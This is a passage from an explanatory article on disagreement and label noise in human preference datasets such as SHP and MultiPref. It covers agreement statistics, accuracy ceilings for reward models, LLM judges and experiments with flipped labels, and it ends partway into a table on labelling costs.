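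Asking experts to write down their standards may not resolve their disagreements either. In *Why Expert Alignment Is Hard*, Lin, Hirota and colleagues (2026) collected nine experts' scores for business proposals and tried to make a language model reproduce them. For seven of the nine, the model became less accurate when it was given the expert's stated criteria as well as their background. Lin and colleagues suggest that experts rely partly on knowledge they can't put into words. The experts also described their criteria only after scoring, so they may have been rationalising, and the method of adding the criteria to the model may have worked badly.

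Adding annotators won't remove genuine disagreement, but it will help measure it. A 3-to-2 split could easily be due to chance, while a 300-to-200 split shows that opinion is divided. Recording only the majority's choice discards the size of the split.

### Experts and crowdworkers judging the same answers

If people notice or want different things, the labels depend on whom a project hires. Jha (2026) measured this in *Whose Gold?* using MultiPref, a dataset of 10,461 comparisons between responses from six language models. Two crowdworkers and two screened experts judged each pair. The two experts gave different labels 50.1% of the time, which includes cases where one chose a winner and the other chose a tie.

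Jha kept only the 2,885 items on which the two experts agreed with each other and so did the two crowdworkers, which avoided the need for a rule to settle disagreements within a pair. The experts' label differed from the crowdworkers' on 23.6% of these items, including 9.2% (about 265 items) on which the two groups chose opposite winners. Jha also compared the researchers who created MT-Bench, another set of model comparisons, with the experts they had recruited. On 246 items where each group was unanimous, the two groups chose opposite winners 8.5% of the time.

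The 9.2% could arise even if experts and crowdworkers had the same preferences. If all four annotators came from the same pool, never chose a tie, and each independently picked the better response 80% of the time, the two pairs would still contradict each other in 11% of the cases where both were unanimous. Comparing two pairs of crowdworkers would show how much of the 9.2% is due to the difference between the pools. Whatever the cause, a small group's unanimous label can be the opposite of another group's.

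The experts and crowdworkers nevertheless ranked the six models in the same order. A ranking uses each model's win rate, which averages over many comparisons, so changes in opposite directions cancel. Suppose a model wins 550 of 1,000 comparisons according to the experts, and the crowdworkers reverse 92 of the results. If 48 wins become losses and 44 losses become wins, the model still has 546 wins. Its win rate only falls from 55.0% to 54.6%, but a reward model trained on the individual labels would learn from all 92 changed labels.

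A ranking changes only when one model gains on its neighbour by more than the gap between them. In MultiPref, switching pools moved win rates by between −2.1 and +2.8 percentage points. The gaps between neighbouring models were 11.1, 2.9, 2.8, 0.8 and 2.5 points. By Jha's estimate, the closest pair had a 38% chance of swapping places, but didn't. Jha then calculated what would happen if more models were spread evenly over the same range of win rates:

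| Models in the ranking | Gap between neighbours (percentage points) | Probability that at least one model moves |
|---|---|---|
| 6 | 4.0 | 28% |
| 10 | 2.2 | 86% |
| 20 | 1.1 | 99.97% |
| 50 | 0.4 | Nearly 100% |

With more models, the gaps are smaller and more pairs could swap. The exact probabilities are less certain. Jha trusts them partly because resampling the real MultiPref items also moved at least one of the six models 28% of the time. But the real gaps are uneven, and the calculation used for the table gives about 60% when applied to them, so the match seems to be a coincidence. How far the models move also matters, since two neighbours swapping places in a ranking of 50 would make little difference to most readers.

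Jha also tested three LLM judges, which are language models prompted to say which of two responses is better. All three agreed more with the crowdworkers than with the experts:

| Judge | Agreement with experts | Agreement with crowdworkers |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.6-35B-A3B | 46.9% | 53.8% |
| Qwen3.6-27B | 42.7% | 47.9% |
| Gemma-4-26B-A4B | 43.2% | 46.9% |

A judge's measured agreement with humans therefore depends partly on which humans its developers hired, but the effect is modest. These figures cover only items on which the judge preferred the same response in both orders. Over all items, the differences shrink to between 2.2 and 4.3 points, and for two of the judges they could be zero. Response order and answer format mattered more. Switching the order of the responses reversed the judges' preference on 24% to 45% of items. When Jha changed only one judge's answer format, the judge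 agreed with its own earlier labels 47.2% of the time.

The reason for the lean towards crowdworkers is unknown. Jha first thought that noise was making the lean look smaller than it was. If so, the most consistent judge should have shown the largest lean, but it showed the smallest, so Jha withdrew the explanation. Another possibility is that these models were trained on crowdworkers' preferences, but Jha could not check this without access to the training data.

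### Is disagreement error or information?

Treating disagreement as error makes most sense for questions with a right answer. In an example from *Maximizing Signal in Human-Model Preference Alignment* by Kraus and Kroll (2025), annotators count how often the name Susan appears in a document. If they get different numbers, at least one has miscounted. Many questions on askengineers and askdocs also have a right answer, at least in part. An annotator judging answers about whether a deck can hold a hot tub is making a mistake if they prefer the wrong one because it sounds convincing. The repeated comparisons also support treating some disagreement as error, because someone who reverses a choice after three days with no new information probably didn't have a firm preference both times.

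Much of the evidence for the opposing view comes from *Diverging Preferences* by Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025), which first appeared in 2024. They found that annotators preferred different responses in 39% of pairs in MultiPref and 24% in HelpSteer2, the predecessor of HelpSteer3-Preference. These figures leave out pairs where every annotator chose either a slight preference or a tie. Three of the researchers then read 50 of the pairs with disagreement from each dataset and recorded the likely causes, allowing more than one per pair.

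| Likely cause of disagreement | MultiPref | HelpSteer2 |
|---|---|---|
| Length and level of detail | 38% | 44% |
| Format, such as lists or headings | 20% | 32% |
| Unclear request | 20% | 22% |
| Taste, for example in poetry | 14% | 22% |
| Technical difficulty | 10% | 10% |
| Errors in a response | 14% | 24% |
| Different ways of refusing | 20% | 0% |

In one pair, the user asked whether a gold or silver necklace makes a better gift. One response was 356 words long and the other 53, and a person could reasonably prefer either. According to Zhang and colleagues, causes of this kind, including unclear requests, influenced more than 75% of the disagreements. If so, discarding the minority's labels trains a model to serve only some of its users.

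They also found that ordinary reward models don't distinguish pairs that divide people from pairs they agree on. When they used the difference between two scores to tell these apart, a Bradley-Terry model trained on majority labels reached 0.458 on a measure where guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1. A model that predicted a range of scores for each response reached 0.615, and was just as good at predicting which response people preferred. Like the ordinary reward models, an LLM judge didn't separate the two kinds of pair. On MultiPref, it named a winner in 73.8% of divided pairs and 73.1% of agreed ones.

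This evidence is weaker on why people disagreed. The researchers inferred the causes from reading the responses, but two responses can differ in length without that difference causing the disagreement. A model can partly predict disagreement, but this adds little evidence about the causes, because careless mistakes are also more common on some pairs, such as those with long or nearly equal responses.

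Kraus and Kroll argue for correcting disagreement about things that anyone can observe, and keeping it when people have to draw on their own beliefs and experience. Even then, they expect some of the variation to be noise, so they wouldn't treat every label as equally informative. They also warn against forcing people to agree. Researchers at UCLA wrote such strict rules for classifying violence on television that their annotators agreed well, but the rules put *America's Funniest Home Videos* in the same category as the crime series *Walker, Texas Ranger*.

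Relabelling SHP is difficult because a single question about helpfulness mixes questions of fact with questions of preference. Two engineers can disagree about whether a deck will hold, which is a matter of fact, and about how much explanation a homeowner needs, which is not. It would help to ask about these separately, and to show the same people the same pair of answers again a few weeks later. If they change their choices, the original disagreement was probably noise. If they still disagree in the same way, they either want different things or understand the instructions differently, and their written reasons may show which. Annotators can also be consistently wrong about a load limit or a dose, so someone still has to check the facts.

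## What does a given level of agreement mean?

Papers about preference datasets usually report this disagreement as one number, such as "63% agreement". The number doesn't show why people disagreed, and it depends on the options offered and which people are compared. Under a few assumptions, though, it gives an upper limit on how well any model could predict the labels.

### Raw agreement, kappa and alpha

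Suppose two annotators compare the same 100 pairs of answers, with one answer on the left of the screen and the other on the right.

| | Second picks left | Second picks right | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| First picks left | 35 | 20 | 55 |
| First picks right | 17 | 28 | 45 |
| Total | 52 | 48 | 100 |

Raw agreement is the share of items on which they give the same label, here (35 + 28)/100, or 63%. But two people who never read the answers would also agree on many of them. If one picks left 55% of the time and the other 52%, they will both pick left on 28.6% of pairs and both pick right on 21.6%, which makes 50.2% by luck alone. Cohen's kappa measures how much of the remaining distance to perfect agreement the annotators covered:

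$$\kappa = \frac{A - A_e}{1 - A_e} = \frac{0.63 - 0.502}{1 - 0.502} \approx 0.26$$

Here $A$ is the raw agreement and $A_e$ is the agreement expected by chance. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, 0 means the same agreement as chance, and a negative value means less agreement than chance. Fleiss' kappa extends the idea to more than two annotators.

Krippendorff's alpha starts from disagreement instead:

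$$\alpha = 1 - \frac{D_o}{D_e}$$

$D_o$ is the observed disagreement, 37% in this example. $D_e$ is the disagreement expected between two labels drawn at random from everyone's pooled labels. The pool has 107 lefts and 93 rights, so two draws differ 50.0% of the time and alpha is also 0.26. Alpha is more useful than kappa when there are many annotators and some skipped items. It can also treat "left" against "tie" as a smaller disagreement than "left" against "right".

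When two labels are equally common, both measures come to about $2A - 1$, where $A$ is the raw agreement. Raw agreement of 80% becomes 0.60, and 63% becomes 0.26, so a paper that gives only kappa can seem to have much worse annotators than one that gives only raw agreement. If annotators instead use three labels, "left", "right" and "tie", equally often, guessing produces only 33% agreement, and the same 63% gives a kappa of about 0.445.

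### High agreement with a low kappa

*PairPref* (Lu, Wu and Zhang, 2026), which tests whether chatbots know when to apply a remembered preference, provides an extreme case. Two annotators checked 400 situations, and one question was whether the user's request was natural and answerable. One annotator rejected three situations and the other rejected six, with no overlap, so they agreed on 391, or 97.75%. If they had chosen the same numbers of rejections at random, their expected agreement would have been 97.77%, so kappa is −0.01.

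Both numbers are correct. The annotators agreed that nearly all the requests were fine. There is no sign that they could recognise the same exceptions, but nine rejections are too few to rule this out.

Preference labels avoid this problem if researchers shuffle which answer appears on the left, since each side then wins about half the time. SHP's pairs are shuffled this way. The skew returns when researchers record which model won, as *From Feelings to Metrics* (2026) notes about its comparisons between LLM judges. Suppose two annotators each prefer model X to model Y on 90% of pairs, and agree on 86%. With the labels "X" and "Y", chance agreement is 82% and kappa is 0.22. With "left" and "right", chance agreement is 50% and kappa is 0.72, though the judgments are the same. The lower figure is the right one for asking whether the annotators can identify the unusual cases in which Y did better.

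When many models are compared, recording the winning model can instead raise alpha. In *Diffusion Large Language Models as Judges* (2026), six people compared 120 pairs of answers written by six models. The researchers left out one person who agreed with the others less than they agreed among themselves, and the remaining five had an alpha of 0.47. They recorded each verdict as the winning model or a tie. A random draw from all these verdicts often gives a model whose answer wasn't in the pair, which no annotator could have chosen. This makes chance agreement look lower, and alpha higher, than if the labels were "left", "right" and "tie". If the six models won equally often and nobody chose a tie, raw agreement of 63% would give an alpha of about 0.56, instead of 0.26 with "left" and "right".

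### Published figures for preference data

*Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Bai, Jones and colleagues, 2022) reports a low but historically useful figure of about 63% agreement between crowdworkers and researchers at Anthropic, an AI company, who labelled about 320 of the same comparisons. The crowdworkers had chatted with Anthropic's language models and, at each turn, picked the more helpful or the more harmful of two replies, depending on the task. Bai and colleagues called the agreement poor compared with similar projects. They had mostly let the crowdworkers decide for themselves what "helpful" and "harmful" meant, and had selected them for the quality of their conversations rather than for agreement.

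With a sample of 320, the 95% confidence interval runs from about 58% to 68%. *Counting on Consensus* (James, 2026) recommends publishing such intervals along with an analysis of where annotators disagree. Anthropic's preference models were several points less accurate on this sample than on the full test set, so the sample may have been harder than usual.

Other projects from that period had higher agreement. In *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022), which describes OpenAI's InstructGPT models, the annotators who produced the training data agreed with each other 72.6% of the time, and a separate group did so 77.3% of the time. OpenAI had screened its contractors with a test. Agreement depends on the question as well as on who answers it. In *Safe RLHF* (2023), crowdworkers agreed 61.65% of the time on a single overall preference, but 69.00% on helpfulness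 and 66.53% on safety when the researchers asked about each separately.

More recent projects cover a wide range of tasks. *TaP* (Jin, Shen and colleagues, 2025) had three PhD students compare answers in Chinese, *TripScore* (Qu, Xiao and colleagues, 2025) had travel professionals compare itineraries, and *TASTE* (Zhu, Hirsch and colleagues, 2026) had designers compare AI-generated graphics. Raters in *Can the Environment Speak for Itself?* (2026) compared conversations with people who have dementia, and raters in *STATe-of-Thoughts* (2026) judged which of two arguments was more persuasive.

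| Source | Who labelled the same pairs | Raw agreement | Chance-corrected | Ties counted? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bai and colleagues | Researchers and crowdworkers, about 320 pairs | 63% | Not given | No |
| Jin and colleagues | Three PhD students, 300 pairs | 77–80% | Not given | Yes |
| Qu and colleagues | Three travel experts per pair, 1,468 pairs | 71.7% | Kappa 0.54 | Third option was "neither is satisfactory" |
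| Zhu and colleagues | Five designers per pair, 4,320 pairs | 57.6%, calculated from the vote splits | Not given for all pairs | No |
| *Can the Environment Speak for Itself?* | Three raters, 400 pairs | Not given | Alpha 0.59 | Yes, three labels |
| *STATe-of-Thoughts* | Participants who passed attention checks | 56.0% | Alpha 0.118 | Probably not |
| *Diffusion Large Language Models as Judges* | Five annotators, 120 pairs | Not given | Alpha 0.47 | Yes |

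The "probably not" is an inference: 56.0% agreement and an alpha of 0.118 fit two equally common labels, for which alpha would be 0.12.

These figures are a poor way to rank annotators, because agreement also depends on how hard the pairs are to judge. Jin and colleagues contrast their students' agreement of nearly 80% with the 60% to 75% common in earlier work. But the answers the students compared came from 65 models of very different sizes, so some of the pairs were probably easy. Qu and colleagues removed every itinerary with a basic mistake, such as a visit to a closed museum, before the experts saw it, so the experts had the harder task of choosing between two workable plans.

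Ties can account for much of the disagreement. In *Diffusion Large Language Models as Judges*, nearly two-thirds of disagreements were between an annotator who called a tie and one who picked a winner. When both annotators picked a winner, kappa averaged 0.68. Requiring annotators to pick a winner would turn some of the disagreements about ties into agreement by chance and others into opposite choices.

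### From agreement to an accuracy ceiling

Suppose that one answer in each pair really is better, and that every annotator picks it with the same probability $p$, independently of the others. Two annotators agree if both are right or both are wrong:

$$A = p^2 + (1-p)^2 \qquad\text{so}\qquad p = \frac{1 + \sqrt{2A - 1}}{2}$$

For $A = 0.63$, the square root is 0.51 and $p$ is 0.755. A model that always picked the better answer would therefore match a single annotator's label 75.5% of the time. This is the accuracy ceiling, the highest accuracy any predictor could reach against these labels. Two annotators agree less often, 63% of the time, because either of them can make a mistake, while the perfect model makes none.

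A majority of three annotators would be right more often than one:

$$p^3 + 3p^2(1-p) \approx 0.849$$

A model that agrees with people more often than they agree with each other may make fewer random mistakes than they do, but it isn't necessarily a better judge in any other way. Anthropic's largest preference model agreed with the company's researchers slightly more often than the crowdworkers did. In *STATe-of-Thoughts*, a language model matched the majority's choice 72.0% of the time, while individuals agreed with each other 56.0% of the time. Part of that gap exists because a majority's choice is more reliable than one person's.

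Researchers have nevertheless used human agreement to estimate the limit. The main hypothesis of *Multilingual Twitter Sentiment Classification* (2016) was that agreement between annotators approximates an upper bound on a classifier's performance. Richie, Grover and Tsui argued against this in a 2022 simulation study, *Inter-annotator agreement is not the ceiling of machine learning performance*, cited in *Bias-Corrected Ceilings of Emotion Predictability from Human Label Variation* (2026).

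Sometimes, however, the agreement rate is the ceiling on a model's accuracy. If annotators always agree on 26% of pairs, and each toss a coin on the other 74% because they have no preference, they will agree on all of the first group and half of the second, which again makes 63%. The best possible model also matches every label in the first group and half in the second, so its accuracy cannot exceed 63%.

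### The general bounds

Real datasets fall between these two cases. To find the possible range, let $m$ be the share of the annotator pool that would choose the more popular answer in a given pair. It lies between 0.5 and 1. A predictor does best by naming the more popular answer, which matches a newly drawn annotator's choice with probability $m$.

The algebra is easier with $d = 2m - 1$, which is 0 when opinion is evenly divided and 1 when everyone agrees. The probability that two annotators agree on the pair is

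$$m^2 + (1-m)^2 = \frac{1 + d^2}{2}$$

Averaging over all pairs, written $E[\cdot]$, gives the raw agreement $A$ and the ceiling $C$:

$$A = \frac{1 + E[d^2]}{2} \qquad C = \frac{1 + E[d]}{2}$$

Since $d$ is never more than 1, $d^2$ is never more than $d$, and so $C$ can't be less than $A$. For the upper bound, the square of an average is never more than the average of the squares, because the difference between them is the variance. So $E[d]$ is at most $\sqrt{E[d^2]}$, which equals $\sqrt{2A-1}$. Together:

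$$A \le C \le \frac{1 + \sqrt{2A-1}}{2}$$

The ceiling reaches its lower bound when each pair either gets a unanimous vote or splits people 50/50, and its upper bound when every pair splits people in the same proportion.

| Raw agreement | Lowest possible ceiling | Highest possible ceiling |
|---|---|---|
| 56% | 56% | 67.3% |
| 63% | 63% | 75.5% |
| 70% | 70% | 81.6% |
| 80% | 80% | 88.7% |
| 90% | 90% | 94.7% |

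A model with 74% accuracy against labels with 63% agreement could be almost perfect if the ceiling is near the top of its range. An accuracy of 85% would be impossible under these assumptions, so measuring it would suggest a mistake, such as test pairs leaking into the training data.

A third annotator doesn't narrow the range. With two options, three labels either all match or split 2 to 1, so the share of unanimous pairs is always $(3A-1)/2$. At 63% agreement that is 44.5%, both when each annotator is right 75.5% of the time and when 74% of the pairs are coin tosses. The two cases differ only with a fourth annotator. All four would agree on 32.8% of pairs in the first case and 35.3% in the second, and telling the cases apart would take well over a thousand pairs.

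### When the assumptions fail

The proof assumes that annotators choose between two options, that they are exchangeable, and that their labels are independent given the item. Exchangeable means that both labels come from the same pool, so it doesn't matter which is counted first. Independent given the item means that, for a fixed pair of answers, knowing one annotator's choice doesn't help predict another's. Annotators who discuss their choices break the independence assumption, and their agreement rises without any gain in accuracy.

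Bai and colleagues' 63% is agreement between researchers and crowdworkers, so it doesn't meet the second condition. The crowdworkers might have agreed with each other on every pair but wanted something different from the researchers, and a model could then predict the crowdworkers' labels perfectly. The ceiling is at least 63%, since copying the researchers' choices achieves that, but the upper bound of 75.5% no longer applies. The 75.5% illustrates what 63% agreement would mean within a single pool and isn't an estimate for Anthropic's dataset.

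The same problem arises on a smaller scale when one careful person and one careless person label every pair. If the careful person is right 90% of the time, 63% agreement implies that the careless one is right about 66% of the time. The ceiling on a model's accuracy then depends on whose labels it has to predict.

A shared bias does more damage, because the agreement figure doesn't reveal it. Suppose that in 70% of pairs the better answer is also the longer one, and each annotator picks it 90% of the time. In the other 30%, the longer answer contains a mistake that people tend to overlook, and each annotator picks the better answer only 10% of the time. Two annotators agree on 82% of pairs in each group, so the formula gives $p = 0.9$, but each annotator chooses the better answer only 66% of the time overall. The bounds still correctly describe how well a model could predict the labels, but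 the more predictable choice is the wrong one in 30% of pairs. Agreement measures reliability, meaning that people would give the same labels again, but it doesn't guarantee validity, meaning that the labels measure what they are supposed to.

The language models that Jin and colleagues used as annotators may be an example. Any two of the six agreed on about 90% to 96% of pairs, far more than the students did, but none agreed with one particular student on more than 80%. That student may have been careless or had unusual tastes, or the models may share preferences that people don't have. The models' agreement with each other doesn't show which explanation is right.

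### Two attempts to adjust for noise

Qu and colleagues wanted to know how good their automatic scoring of travel plans was, given that the experts themselves disagreed. Their formula is the one above, adapted to $K$ options so that two people can make different mistakes:

$$A = r^2 + \frac{(1-r)^2}{K-1}$$

With three options and 71.69% agreement, a single expert is right with probability $r = 0.839$. The scoring method matched the experts' choices on 60.29% of pairs. After adjusting for expert mistakes, Qu and colleagues estimate that the method picks the truly better plan 68.9% of the time, which is 82.1% of a single expert's accuracy.

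The method is sensible, but the adjustment is too large. It assumes that the 60.29% measures agreement with one expert, but Qu and colleagues compared their scores with the majority of three experts. By their own assumptions, that majority is right about 96% of the time, so expert mistakes can explain much less of the mismatch. Putting 96% into the same formula gives roughly 62% instead of 68.9%.

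To check their assumptions, they calculated how often all three experts should agree and got about 59%, which matched the observed figure. This match supports the assumptions less than it seems to, because the share of unanimous pairs depends mostly on the pairwise agreement used in the formula. If the experts always agreed on some pairs and chose at random on the rest, they would be unanimous on 57.5% of pairs if the random choices were between two of the options, and on 62.3% if they were among all three. A mixture of the two would also fit the observed 59%.

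In TASTE, five designers judged each pair of images on one of nine criteria, such as typography or color harmony. All five agreed on 17.3% of pairs, 36.1% split 4 to 1, and 46.6% split 3 to 2. Zhu and colleagues compare their models with a "leave-one-out" ceiling, which they describe as the accuracy of one designer against the majority of the other four. They calculate it by dividing the number of majority votes on each pair by five, which gives 1, 0.8 or 0.6, and averaging over all pairs, which gives 0.741.

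This calculation includes the designer's own vote in the majority. In a 3-to-2 split, a designer on the winning side actually faces four others who are split 2 to 2, and one on the losing side faces a 3-to-1 majority for the other image. If an even split earns half credit, the average designer scores 0.3 on such pairs, not 0.6. The corrected average is

$$0.173 \times 1 + 0.361 \times 0.8 + 0.466 \times 0.3 \approx 0.602$$

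Designers who chose at random would score 0.6875 under the published formula and 0.5, the correct value for chance agreement, under the corrected one. A value of 0.741 under the published formula is therefore less impressive than it looks.

Zhu and colleagues' best model matched the majority of the five designers on 61.1% of pairs, which they describe as about 13 points below the ceiling. Compared with the corrected figure, the model does about as well as one designer predicting the others, although the two targets differ slightly because the model's includes all five votes.

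Even so, one designer's performance isn't the limit for a model. If all the designers were equally accurate on every pair, their 57.6% agreement would imply that each is right with probability $p = 0.695$, and a perfect model would match the majority of five 83% of the time. If the designers always agreed on some pairs and chose at random on the rest, it would match the majority only 57.6% of the time. The share of unanimous pairs suggests that the truth is closer to the first case, which predicts 16.5%, than to the second, which predicts 20.5%. The model can therefore probably still improve.

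Zhu and colleagues also recommend reporting accuracy separately for each kind of split, which is useful whichever ceiling is right. Their best model was correct on only 65.3% of the pairs where all five designers agreed. Few of those labels are likely to be accidents, so noise can't explain most of the model's mistakes there.

### What SteamSHP's accuracy can show

None of these calculations is possible for SHP, because each pair has only one combined label. The dataset therefore has no agreement figure, and its accuracy ceiling is unknown. Experts chose the higher-voted comment 62.4% of the time, but this can't substitute for an agreement figure because the experts, like Anthropic's researchers, came from a different pool and gave a different kind of label.

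Accuracy figures are available for models trained on SHP. The dataset's creators released two, SteamSHP-XL (3 billion parameters) and SteamSHP-Large (780 million), both versions of Google's language model FLAN-T5. Each model reads a post, two responses marked A and B, and a question asking which response is better, then outputs A or B. According to *Stanford Human Preferences Dataset (SHP)*, the XL model is right on 72.8% of the test data and the Large model on 72.0%.

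The models also learned from the helpfulness comparisons that Bai and colleagues had collected at Anthropic, and the test data includes some of those. According to Stanford NLP's *SteamSHP-Large*, the page that documents the smaller model, the model's creators trained it on 125,000 of the 392,000 available examples. From SHP they used only pairs with a score ratio of at least 2, and no more than five pairs from each post. They tested it on 18,621 of 20,753 examples, leaving out those too long for the model. About one in nine of the available test examples came from Anthropic.

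SteamSHP-Large's accuracy varies widely by subject. It was right on 66.6% of pairs from askbaking and 82.3% from asksocialscience, but the latter has at most 188 test pairs, so its margin of error is more than 5 points either way. On Anthropic's helpfulness data, accuracy was 73.1%, which is 10 points above the agreement between researchers and crowdworkers. This would be puzzling if a model's accuracy could never exceed human agreement, although the two figures come from different samples.

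The accuracy ceiling on these test examples must be at least 72.8%, apart from sampling error, because SteamSHP already reaches that. A model can therefore predict a good deal about the labels from the text alone. But 72.8% gives no upper limit, and we can't tell from it how many of the remaining 27.2% are SteamSHP's mistakes and how many are wrong labels.

Suppose that the model's mistakes and the labels' mistakes are independent. If SteamSHP picks the more helpful response 80% of the time, and 88% of the labels are right, they will match 72.8% of the time:

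$$0.80 \times 0.88 + 0.20 \times 0.12 = 0.728$$

The model and the labels will also match 72.8% of the time if the model is right on 90% of pairs and the labels on 78.5%, or if the model is right on 72.8% and the labels are perfect. A developer would want to fix the labels in the first case and the model in the second.

The mistakes are probably not independent, either, because SteamSHP learned from labels of the same kind. If askculinary's voters reward jokes, the model can learn to choose the joke, and the test will count that choice as correct. Timing clues could have a similar effect. SHP's timing rule favours newer comments, so an opening such as "As others have said" is a clue to a comment's label that is unrelated to its helpfulness. SteamSHP could therefore be worse at recognising helpful answers than its accuracy suggests.

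SHP's creators recommend reporting accuracy as a curve across score ratios instead of a single figure, since strong preferences are easier to predict than weak ones. This curve is SHP's closest possible equivalent to TASTE's separate figures for unanimous and divided pairs. Low accuracy at ratios near 1 is hard to interpret, because close scores could mean noisy labels or two equally good comments. Mistakes on pairs with a high ratio and a large lead in votes are more informative, because chance alone is unlikely to have decided those labels. These mistakes are more likely to come from a weakness in the model or a bias in the votes.

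## How much harm does the noise do, and how much can cleaning repair?

If 12% of SHP's labels are wrong, the harm depends on whether the errors follow a pattern. Random errors make a reward model's predictions of what people prefer less confident, which more data can offset, but errors that mostly favour jokes train the model to score jokes too highly.

### Random flips and biased labels

Suppose people prefer answer A to answer B 90% of the time, but a software fault reverses 30% of the labels at random. A then wins 0.7 × 0.9 + 0.3 × 0.1, or 66%, of the comparisons. If $p$ is the share of people who prefer A, $\varepsilon$ is the flip rate and $q$ is the share of labels that favour A, then

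$$q - 0.5 = (1 - 2\varepsilon)(p - 0.5)$$

In this example, the flips cut A's margin above 50% from 40 percentage points to 16. A stays ahead at any flip rate below 50%, so a reward model can still learn which answer people prefer. But the Bradley-Terry score difference that best fits the labels falls from $\ln(0.9/0.1)$, about 2.20, to $\ln(0.66/0.34)$, about 0.66.

Detecting a smaller lead takes more data. Random error in an average shrinks with the square root of the number of labels, so measuring a small lead equally well at a flip rate of $\varepsilon$ takes about $1/(1-2\varepsilon)^2$ times as many labels as it would without noise. That is 1.6 times as many at a flip rate of 10% and 6.25 times as many at 30%. At 50%, no amount of data helps, because A and B win equally often whatever people prefer.

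Bias can make a model score the less helpful answer higher. If 60% of askculinary's readers would find a set of instructions more helpful than a joke, but the joke wins the vote 60% of the time, the best-fitting score difference is 0.41 in the joke's favour. More data would only bring the model's estimate closer to that figure.

Small biases can matter too. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (2026), which is about how annotators' own state affects their judgments, considers a shift from 0.50 to 0.53 in the probability of preferring one response. This corresponds to a score difference of only 0.12, but training a language model to write higher-scoring responses can make the bias more visible in what it writes.

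### Tests with deliberately flipped labels

Researchers can measure the effect of random mistakes by adding some themselves. Shen, Sharma and Qin (2024), in *Towards Data-Centric RLHF*, reversed a share of the labels in four datasets and trained reward models on the result. The datasets were Anthropic's comparisons of helpfulness and harmlessness, votes from Chatbot Arena, PKU-SafeRLHF, which is about safety, and UltraFeedback, whose labels come from GPT-4's ratings. This is how much of its best accuracy each model kept when 30% of the labels were reversed:

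| Model | Anthropic | UltraFeedback | Chatbot Arena | PKU-SafeRLHF |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OPT, 350 million parameters | 88.6% | 95.0% | 94.9% | 92.6% |
| TinyLlama, 1 billion | 90.1% | 95.4% | 95.4% | 94.4% |
| Llama 2, 7 billion | 78.9% | 93.3% | 94.6% | 84.9% |
| Llama 2 Chat, 7 billion | 92.7% | 93.6% | 92.4% | 90.7% |

Shen and colleagues conclude that reward models hold up well until 30% to 40% of the labels are wrong. The table shows the percentage of its best accuracy that a model keeps, which understates the loss because a model that guesses is still right half the time. If a model's best accuracy is 70%, guessing would keep 71% of it. Keeping 95% would mean an accuracy of 66.5%, which is still most of the advantage over guessing. Keeping 78.9%, the lowest figure in the table, would mean an accuracy of about 55%, with about three-quarters of the advantage gone.

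As the flip rate rose, the models became less confident, and their probabilities for the preferred response moved towards 0.5, as the formula predicts. Accuracy does not measure this change because it depends only on which response scores higher.

Large datasets can also tolerate some noise because they contain more labels than a model needs. Shen and colleagues found that 10% to 25% of Anthropic's data was enough to reach 95% of full accuracy. By the formula above, a dataset with 30% flips is worth about as much as a clean one 16% of its size, so the flips should have reduced accuracy by around 5%. They reduced it by between 7% and 21%, possibly because large models memorise individual wrong labels, which the formula doesn't account for.

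These experiments did not include SHP, because Shen and colleagues excluded all Reddit data over Reddit's terms of service. They also tested only random flips, so we can infer little from their results about noise from jokes or herding.

Newer tests of random noise mostly give similar results. *Beyond Binary Preferences* (2026) used ratings on a scale and replaced some of them with random ones. Accuracy on RewardBench, a standard test for reward models, fell from 84.3% with clean labels to 80.4% with a quarter of them random, 75.7% with half and 72.2% with three-quarters. Random labels are often right by chance, so randomizing a given share of labels adds less noise than flipping the same share. Accuracy fell more in harder categories, such as reasoning.

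One systematic error did little harm in the same experiments. When the researchers shifted the ratings along the scale, accuracy stayed between 80.8% and 84.6%. An annotator who consistently exaggerates or understates differences probably doesn't teach the model to favour any particular kind of answer, unlike one who consistently prefers long answers.

Other recent tests use direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains a language model on preference pairs without a separate reward model. DPO makes the preferred response more probable and the rejected one less probable, relative to a frozen copy of the model. In *When Human Preferences Flip* (2025), models trained with DPO got worse quickly as the flip rate rose. The chance of a flip in that test depended on features of the responses, such as their length, so the model could learn the pattern of mistakes. But Luo, Kesireddy and Vallepu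 (2026) also report a steady decline for DPO at flip rates from 10% to 30% in *Reliability-Weighted Direct Preference Optimization*. So even when a reward model's accuracy stays stable, a language model trained on the same labels may not be as stable.

### Could half of SHP's labels be wrong?

One recent estimate of the noise in SHP is very high. In *Optimal Transport for LLM Reward Modeling from Noisy Preference*, Pan, Yang and colleagues (2026) ran Cleanlab, a program that flags labels that are improbable according to a trained model, on five datasets.

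| Dataset | Examples | Flagged as possibly mislabelled |
|---|---|---|
| SHP | 355,456 | 47.8% |
| Anthropic | 321,600 | 39.0% |
| UltraFeedback | 97,816 | 6.1% |
| HelpSteer | 28,264 | 3.6% |
| PKU-SafeRLHF | 118,251 | 1.4% |

The 47.8% figure for SHP can't be the share of labels that were randomly reversed. If it were, no model could match more than 52.2% of the labels, but SteamSHP matches about 73%.

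Pan and colleagues study models that learn from one response at a time, which probably fits SHP poorly because its labels record only that one comment beat another. A good comment that lost to an excellent one may look mislabelled on its own, and the same comment can win one pair and lose the next. HelpSteer suits this method much better because its annotators rated each response. The table may therefore show which datasets contain comparisons rather than which contain mistakes.

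### What a fixed budget buys

The most direct evidence about training on SHP comes from *Human or Synthetic?*, in which Banerjee and colleagues asked whether developers should spend a fixed budget on preference data from people or from a language model. They trained Olmo-3-7B, Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen-2.5-7B, three openly available models with 7 to 8 billion parameters. They first trained each model to imitate the preferred responses (supervised fine-tuning), then trained it on the preference pairs with DPO.

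For the synthetic data, an 8-billion-parameter model wrote conversations, each ending in two alternative replies. A larger model, Qwen-3-32B, then compared the replies 32 times in random order, and the majority decided the label. A helpfulness pair cost \$0.0102 and a summarisation pair \$0.0194. Judging made up nearly all of the cost, including \$1,053 of the \$1,068 spent on the helpfulness data.

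Banerjee and colleagues estimated the price of a human label at \$1.30, based on an Anthropic project that had paid crowdworkers at least \$60,000 for 39,000 to 45,000 samples. Those workers were trying to provoke harmful replies, which is a different job from comparing two answers. The researchers call \$1.30 a replication cost, meaning what a developer might pay to commission similar data today. SHP's labels cost nothing in wages, and HelpSteer3's probably cost more than \$1.30 because several people judged each pair and explained their choices. Prices from \$1.00 to \$1.60 led to the same conclusions.

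| Budget | Human-labelled pairs | Synthetic helpfulness pairs |
|---|---|---|
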